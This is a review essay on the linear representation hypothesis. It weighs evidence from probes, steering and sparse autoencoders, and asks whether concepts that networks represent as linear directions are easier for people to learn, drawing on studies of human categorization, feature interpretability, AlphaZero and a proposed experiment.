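The linear representation hypothesis, which is still debated, holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Early support came from models that assign a vector to each word. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". But analogies like this did not always hold. Lee and colleagues report that one set of word vectors solved 75 percent of the analogies in earlier tests but fewer than 30 percent in a larger test.

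Park, Choe and Veitch gave the hypothesis a formal version in 2023, based on pairs that differ in one concept. Lee and colleagues summarize it as three claims: the differences for all pairs lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the last claim as

Pr(concept | h + αv) > Pr(concept | h),

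where α is the amount of the direction added. Other concepts that can vary independently should keep the same probability.

Park and colleagues connected reading and steering by changing how they measured angles, so that independent concepts became perpendicular. In the earlier example with activations (c, c + u), one suitable rule multiplies two vectors x and y as x₁y₁ + (x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁). Under this rule, the steering direction (1, 1) is perpendicular to (0, 1), and its product with the activations is c, so it can also be used to read the concept. The theory covers only the final layer, but most experiments find the clearest linear directions in middle layers. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem.

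The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent all features as directions, so a single counterexample would refute it. The weak form says only that they represent some features this way, which is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues propose testing one claim at a time, for a stated model, layer, feature and set of inputs. They also recommend saying whether the claim is that a probe can read the feature or that the network uses it.

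Lee and colleagues describe a study in which a linear formula could recover relations that often appear in training text, such as the one between a country and its capital, but not rarer ones, such as the one between a company and its chief executive.

### Circles, spirals and regions

Days of the week are a well-known exception to the strong form. Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in order around one circle and the months around another. A weighted sum can separate any set of consecutive points on a circle from the rest, so a probe could pick out the weekend but not the set of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. A single fixed vector also can't represent "two days later", because the step from Monday to Wednesday points in a different direction from the step from Friday to Sunday.

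A feature with two coordinates may just be two separate linear features, as latitude and longitude could be. Engels and colleagues count a feature as irreducible only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. The circles came close to meeting this test. Changing the activations along the circles also changed how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions that involve counting forward in days or months, so the models were using them.

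Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are linear in a broader sense, since each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. They object to the claim that every feature has only one dimension. A sparse autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many separate directions, so its output may look like many unrelated concepts until someone groups those directions.

Researchers have since found other shapes. Lee and colleagues list two studies from 2025 that found spirals, one for numbers in addition problems and one for the elements of the periodic table. They also list an older type of network that represents a token's position with concentric layers. If examples of one category form a ring around examples of another, the two categories' convex hulls overlap, so no linear probe on those dimensions can separate them.

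Crabbé and van der Schaar dropped the linear assumption by replacing concept activation vectors with concept activation regions, which can have curved boundaries or consist of several clusters. Their classifier compares new activations with labeled examples, giving closer examples more weight, much as exemplar models of human learning do. The disadvantage is that a region doesn't provide a single vector to add to the network's activations. A more flexible boundary is also more likely to fit accidental patterns, which is one reason many researchers still prefer linear probes.

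### What probe accuracy can and cannot show

Even a linear probe can fit accidental patterns when there are many dimensions. Marks trained probes on 2,400 statements in 5,120 dimensions. By Cover's count, a linear probe can generally fit any labeling of so few points, so success on the training statements would not be evidence that the probe had found a concept. Accuracy on new examples is more informative, but a probe may still classify them correctly by memorizing.

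Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorize. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, a researcher gives each word a random label and uses that label every time the word occurs. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only learn them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95 percent on the real task and 90 percent on the control is less convincing than one that scores 92 and 60.

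*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used this comparison for probes that identified words and their grammatical forms. Linear probes were more selective than nonlinear probes with a hidden layer. The nonlinear probes could extract more information about word identity, but some of their extra accuracy came from memorization.

Even when a probe is selective, the direction it finds may not be specific to one concept. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examined arithmetic in three language models and found that probes succeeded in 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases (89 percent). But the subspaces for most pairs of concepts overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because many of the concepts depended on the same digits. A probe for one of these concepts could succeed largely by reading another.

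A stricter test is whether a direction still works when something else changes. Suppose each of the four combinations of two features activates its own unit. Every way of dividing the combinations is then linearly separable, including XOR. But the direction for f₁ found by comparing 10 with 00 does not distinguish 11 from 01, because both have a projection of zero onto it.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used this kind of transfer test. Language models learned whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words, and then all the correct answers reversed without warning. In some sessions, a model reversed its answers to the other words after only one mistake. Zeng and Wang trained probes on two of the words to detect which set of answers was currently correct, then tested them on the other two. Transfer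 accuracy averaged 85 percent in the sessions with quick reversal and 75 percent in the others. Probes identified the words themselves with about 99 percent accuracy in both kinds of session, so this accuracy did not predict whether the model would adapt.

Zeng and Wang also trained models to make the direction for each part of the task more consistent, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with quick reversal rose from 16 to 43 percent. This is better evidence than any probe result could be that the arrangement of activations affects behavior, although the training changed the models' weights and may have had other effects.

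## Whether linear directions predict which machine concepts people find easy

If a weighted sum of activations can identify a concept, the concept may seem simple, and therefore easy for people to learn. The experiments on human category learning suggest an argument against this inference:

1. A concept that researchers find as a linear direction is linearly separable (LS) in the network's activation space.
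2. Linear separability does not in itself make a category easier for people.
3. So the fact that a concept is a linear direction is a poor guide to how easily people can learn it.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, though it may be right. The first premise is about activation space, while the evidence for the second comes from psychological space. And even if separability does not help people learn, concepts that are linear directions could tend to be easy for some other reason.

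### What the premises establish

The first premise holds for a linear probe's direction if the probe classifies new examples accurately. It need not hold for a steering vector, which can change a network's output without separating anything. In the basic sparse autoencoder described earlier, a feature is active exactly when a weighted sum exceeds a cutoff, so the premise is true by construction. But some newer versions keep only the features with the largest sums for each input. Whether a feature is active then also depends on the other features' sums, so a single cutoff may not separate the inputs that activate it from the rest.

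The experiments behind the second premise defined separability by features that people could see, such as shape, size and shading. But a person learning from pictures never sees a network's activations. If a researcher passed the same pictures through a different network, a category could change from LS to non-linearly separable (NLS) in activation space, and people would find it just as easy to learn. Separability in activation space therefore can't itself affect how easily people learn from a given set of pictures. It can only predict ease if it correlates with something in the pictures or in people's knowledge that does affect learning.

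The second premise is also least secure for the kind of category networks represent. Machine concepts often have thousands of examples that vary in many ways, so they are more like the large categories of Blair and Homa, where separability helped, than like three geometric figures.

In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested a theory that would connect the two spaces. According to this theory, the adult brain represents each image as a point in a fixed space, and people learn a new object by adjusting a linear boundary in that space. If a network's activations resemble the brain's space, people should be able to learn concepts that are linear directions in the network this way. Models of this type, using high-level features from image networks, predicted much but not all of how people learned new objects. This is a good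 reason to consider activation space when predicting which concepts people find easy. But a linear boundary can still be slow to learn, and the study did not compare LS concepts with NLS ones.

In *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) collected 511,400 judgments from 2,570 people, who sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The researchers described the images by five sets of features, ranging from raw pixels to the activations of two networks trained to classify images, and then fitted prototype and exemplar models to people's judgments.

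The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. Prototype models with adjustable weights predicted people's judgments about as well as exemplar models, which compared each image with all stored examples. The best prototype model predicted people's second most common answer 2 percent more often than the exemplar model. By contrast, most laboratory studies with simple figures had favored exemplar models.

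These results don't show that people find the categories easy because they are linearly separable. Participants already knew what cats and trucks were, so the study measured classification rather than learning. Battleday and colleagues also warn that the two networks had learned features suited to linear boundaries, which could favor prototype models. The two kinds of model also performed comparably when given raw pixels, but neither predicted people's responses well.

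Their simulations suggest another explanation, that a prototype model can fit people's answers closely even if people compare images with remembered examples. With complex categories in a few dimensions, exemplar models increasingly outperformed prototype models as the number of training examples grew. In many dimensions, both kinds of model did equally well with enough examples.

Battleday and colleagues suggest that people acquire the features they use to represent objects early in life, through slow exposure to the natural world, and that natural categories have simple boundaries in the resulting space. Artificial categories may not. If so, the laboratory results could hold for artificial categories while linear directions still predict which natural concepts people find easy.

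### Familiarity as a common cause

Training on human-labeled data could make linear directions and easy concepts correlate even if neither affects the other. A network that labels photographs usually scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations in its last layer, so training pushes the labeled categories toward being linearly separable there. The labels are words like "dog" and "truck", which people use because they already have those concepts.

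The resulting correlation could be misleading. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 concepts are familiar, and that 90 percent of these are linear directions and 90 percent are easy. Of the 500 unfamiliar concepts, 50 percent are linear directions and 30 percent are easy. Suppose also that within each group, linear directions are no easier than other concepts. People would still find 69 percent of all linear directions easy, compared with 40 percent of the other concepts. But linearity would not help predict which unfamiliar concepts are easy, and those are the ones people might most want to learn from a machine.

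Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, found that concepts occupy approximately convex regions in networks for images, sound, text, human activity and medical images. Examples from two convex regions that do not overlap are linearly separable. Gärdenfors argues that convexity helps people learn concepts from a few examples. But Tětková and colleagues used convexity to predict how well the networks performed after further training, not how well people learned.

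*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares the convexity of concepts in networks with how well the networks' choices of the odd one out among three items match people's choices. It reports that the two tend to be correlated in image networks. This is evidence that convex regions partly reflect the similarities people see, although choosing an odd one out is a different task from learning a category.

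A network can also perform well without keeping familiar concepts in an easily readable form. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-level chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper layers. A direction from a deeper layer may therefore be less likely to match a concept chess players already have.

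### Hard linear concepts and easy nonlinear ones

A linear concept can be hard to learn even when it is LS in both spaces. For example, the items could be rows of 21 tiles, each black or white. The experimenter secretly picks one row as a template, and the category contains every row that matches it on at least 11 tiles. A single network unit could compute the number of matches, so the category is a linear direction. It is also LS in the tile colors, which people can see.

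People would probably still struggle to learn it. About 81 percent of possible rows match the template on between 8 and 13 tiles, so most members resemble the template only slightly more than non-members do. The color of any one tile predicts the right answer only 59 percent of the time. A learner would have to combine many weak clues without knowing which color counted toward membership at each position.

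A nonlinear concept, however, can be easy for people to learn. For example, a layer might have one unit for the color of each sock in photographs of two socks, each black or white. No weighted sum of these two units can separate matching pairs from mismatched ones, because telling them apart is an exclusive-or (XOR) problem. But people readily notice whether two socks match, so they should need only a few examples to learn the category.

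The tiles show that people don't always find linear directions easy, and the socks show that they can find other concepts easy too. These examples don't show how common such cases are, so linear directions could still be easier on average.

How far examples lie from the boundary may predict which concepts people find easy better than whether a boundary exists. In the tile category, most rows lie close to the boundary. In *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model*, Sofer, Crouzet and Serre (2015) trained classifiers on photographs of scenes and measured each photograph's distance from the boundary for several tasks, such as recognizing a beach or an outdoor scene. A measure based on these distances accurately predicted how people's responses varied, both between tasks and between sets of images. People already knew these categories, so it is still unclear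 whether distance also predicts how fast they learn new ones.

### How well people understand network features

Several experiments have tested whether people can work out what a direction in an image network represents. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single units with directions that can combine many units. The researchers used dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, to find these directions.

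On each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images shared the pattern of the first nine. The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments and analyzed the answers of the 392 who completed them successfully. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Experiment | Network | Single units | Combined directions |
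|---|---|---|---|
| First | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Second, with related subjects in both sets of images | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Third, with the same control | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the second experiment, both sets of images showed related subjects, which removed a shortcut. If all the weakly activating images had shown monkeys, for example, participants could have rejected a new picture of a monkey without understanding what the nine images in the other set had in common. With this change, the advantage of the combined directions nearly doubled.

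A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others, so linearity can't explain why people understood some directions better than others. A more likely reason is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result for another image network, AlexNet. People found single units harder to interpret than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

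Two years later, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, compared features from six image networks, all extracted with sparse autoencoders. They analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with maps of where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, and others described the feature in words.

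The median score for locating features ranged from 71 for the network DINOv2 to 86 for a network trained on labeled images, on a scale where 50 is chance. People also described the features of the labeled-image network more consistently. A network's performance on image tasks did not predict how well people understood its features.

Two other properties of the networks were correlated with how easy their features were to understand. Features were easier in networks where each feature was active in a small part of an image, and the rank correlation between this measure and the location scores was 0.91. Features were also easier in networks that agreed with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. One of the two measures of this agreement had a significant correlation with the location scores, 0.84. These correlations are imprecise because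 they are based on only six networks, and they do not show that the same properties predict which features within a network are easy.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, which they were worst at locating, so their confidence was a poor measure of their understanding. Researchers who only ask people whether a feature makes sense may therefore overestimate how well those people understand it. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for instance, 16 students answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether features and single units were interpretable.

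To test understanding, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked sixteen people to identify what activated two features, then predict how active each would be in different parts of new images. Most recognized the features as "branches" and "water", but the average correlations between participants' predictions and the real activations were only 0.51 and 0.63. A language model that read captions of the image parts scored 0.66 and 0.88.

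Chiaburu and colleagues then used the language model to score features from 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and image collection. Every autoencoder reconstructed the activations well, accounting for at least 89 percent of their variation, but no average interpretability score reached 0.5. Standard measures of reconstruction, sparsity and overlap between directions did not strongly predict these scores. The captions may have left out visual details, so some low scores could reflect poor captions instead of obscure features. Still, the researchers point out that a network's activations can break down into sparse, nearly perpendicular directions that mean nothing to people.

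How researchers present a feature may also affect how easy it seems. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tested how a description's format affects understanding, with 24 experts and 12 language-model features. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), 32 people chose the best names for 15 image features and preferred one naming method's labels to another's. Both methods labeled the same features, so a bad name could make a direction seem more obscure than it is.

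Researchers increasingly use language models to judge features because testing people is slow. In *C²R* (2026), three people used written explanations to predict when 30 language-model features would be active, and GPT-5-mini's judgments matched theirs 97.3 percent of the time. Such agreement makes it practical to screen thousands of features. But because the people were given explanations, the result is only weak evidence of how easily people could learn the concepts from examples.

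In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), people learned from examples. Ninety-one people sorted a new image on each of 120 trials, and another 82 learned which images brought larger rewards. The category boundary was the midpoint of a single dimension that people can interpret, with half the images on each side. Almost all the pretrained networks tested predicted people's choices better than chance. Because every category depended on one cutoff, the experiment could not show whether people would have found a category that is not linearly separable harder to learn.

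### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides a more direct test of whether people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a linear direction. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or instruction. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for vectors that might represent concepts new to chess players.

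They first checked whether each concept was teachable, meaning that another AI system could learn it from examples. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also looked for concepts that contained information missing from human games. They then selected chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept, together with AlphaZero's solutions.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve some of these puzzles. They then studied examples with AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total.

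| Player | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

The percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players solved five, three, two and one more puzzles after studying, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16.

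The players may also have improved for reasons unrelated to the concepts, such as practice or learning to consider the kinds of surprising moves that AlphaZero favors. There was no control group that studied other AlphaZero games, which would have helped to rule out these explanations. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), calls the human study "preliminary" and the result a proof of concept.

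The result suggests that exceptional players can learn something from unfamiliar linear concepts. But it doesn't show that linear concepts are generally easy, because Schut and colleagues had already selected the few that another AI system could learn. All the candidates that failed that test were linear directions too. Since so many failed, linearity seems to be a poor guide to whether a concept can be taught to a machine, although people might have been able to learn some of the rejected concepts.

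### An experiment that would separate the two spaces

None of these studies tested whether people learn concepts more easily when they are linear directions than when they are not. Schut and colleagues assumed that concepts were linear and acknowledge that their method may miss nonlinear ones. Both studies by Colin and colleagues compared different linear directions. To find out whether linearity predicts ease, researchers would need to compare categories that are linearly separable in both spaces, in neither, and in only one.

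Drawings of invented insects with six two-valued features could provide all four kinds. Suppose that people perceive the features separately. In one layer of a network, five units record features 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a sixth unit records only whether features 1 and 2 differ. The researchers could then use two rules, each applied to three features while the others stay constant:

- **Two out of three:** An insect belongs to the category if at least two of the three features have the value 1.
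- **Switch:** If the second of the three features is 0, look at the first feature. If it is 1, look at the third. The insect belongs to the category if the feature to look at has the value 1.

| Rule | Features used | Psychological space | Activation space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two out of three | 4, 5 and 6 | LS | LS |
| Two out of three | 1, 2 and 3 | LS | NLS |
| Switch | 1, 2 and 3 | NLS | LS |
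| Switch | 4, 5 and 6 | NLS | NLS |

The network's unusual treatment of features 1 and 2 turns each rule into a version of the other. For example, the switch rule on features 1, 2 and 3 selects the insects 100, 101, 011 and 111. In the network's three corresponding units, these become 110, 111, 011 and 101, the four combinations with at least two 1s.

The two-out-of-three rule is Type IV of the six classification problems, and the switch rule is Type III. The context model predicts almost the same accuracy for both. The switch rule has a slightly shorter formula, so an advantage for the two-out-of-three rule would be hard to attribute to rule length.

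Results from a real network would be less clear-cut. Researchers would need to draw each insect in many poses, pass the drawings through a network trained on natural images, and test linear probes on drawings not used to train the probes. They could call a category LS in a layer if a linear probe sorted at least 95 percent of the new drawings correctly, and NLS if a nonlinear probe reached that level but no linear probe came close. Linear probes can often read both single features and their combinations from large layers, so the second kind of category in the table might be hard to find. It would be more likely to turn up in a layer with fewer units.

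Before anyone learned the categories, a separate group would rate how similar pairs of insects looked. If matching on two features together raised the ratings more than expected from each match alone, people might be combining those features, and the researchers should choose different ones. They should also repeat the experiment with many sets of insects, because one pair of features could be unusually easy or hard to notice.

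With about 75 people learning each kind of category, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of just under half a standard deviation between any two groups, roughly the size of the NLS advantage in the replication by Levering and colleagues. Participants would first learn to classify eight insects with feedback. They would then classify insects with new values on the three irrelevant features, without feedback, to show whether they had learned which features mattered.

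A larger version could vary all six features during training, so that each category had 32 members instead of four and memorizing individual insects would be impractical. If separability in psychological space helped only in this version, the results from small categories would give only weak support to the argument's second premise.

The researchers could also use two measures from *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020), which studied groups of images that networks had formed on their own. Learnability is how well people can extend a grouping to new images after seeing a few examples. Describability is whether a short description can replace those examples. To test describability, participants could write down what they had learned, and new people could try to sort the insects using only those descriptions.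 The two measures would differ for a category that people learn well but can't describe.

If people learned the two-out-of-three rule faster on both sets of features, that would mean separability in psychological space helps them, and the second premise would be false for these categories. If they learned all four categories equally well, that would support both the premise and the conclusion. An advantage for the switch rule on both sets would also support the premise, but it could arise because the switch rule is slightly shorter.

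The most surprising result would be that people learned the first and third categories in the table faster than the other two. Linear directions would then be a useful guide to which categories people find easy, even though the features people appear to use gave no reason to expect it. The likely explanation would be that people combine features 1 and 2 as the network does, and that the similarity ratings had not shown this. The network would then describe psychological space better than the ratings do.

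Using invented insects would keep familiarity from influencing the results, but familiarity matters for the concepts that networks actually learn. A second study could therefore take several hundred concepts from one network, some readable with a linear probe and others only with a nonlinear one. One group would rate how familiar each concept was, and another would learn the concepts from examples. If the linearly readable concepts were easier to learn overall, but no easier than equally familiar concepts that needed a nonlinear probe, then familiarity ratings would predict ease of learning better than a probe would.
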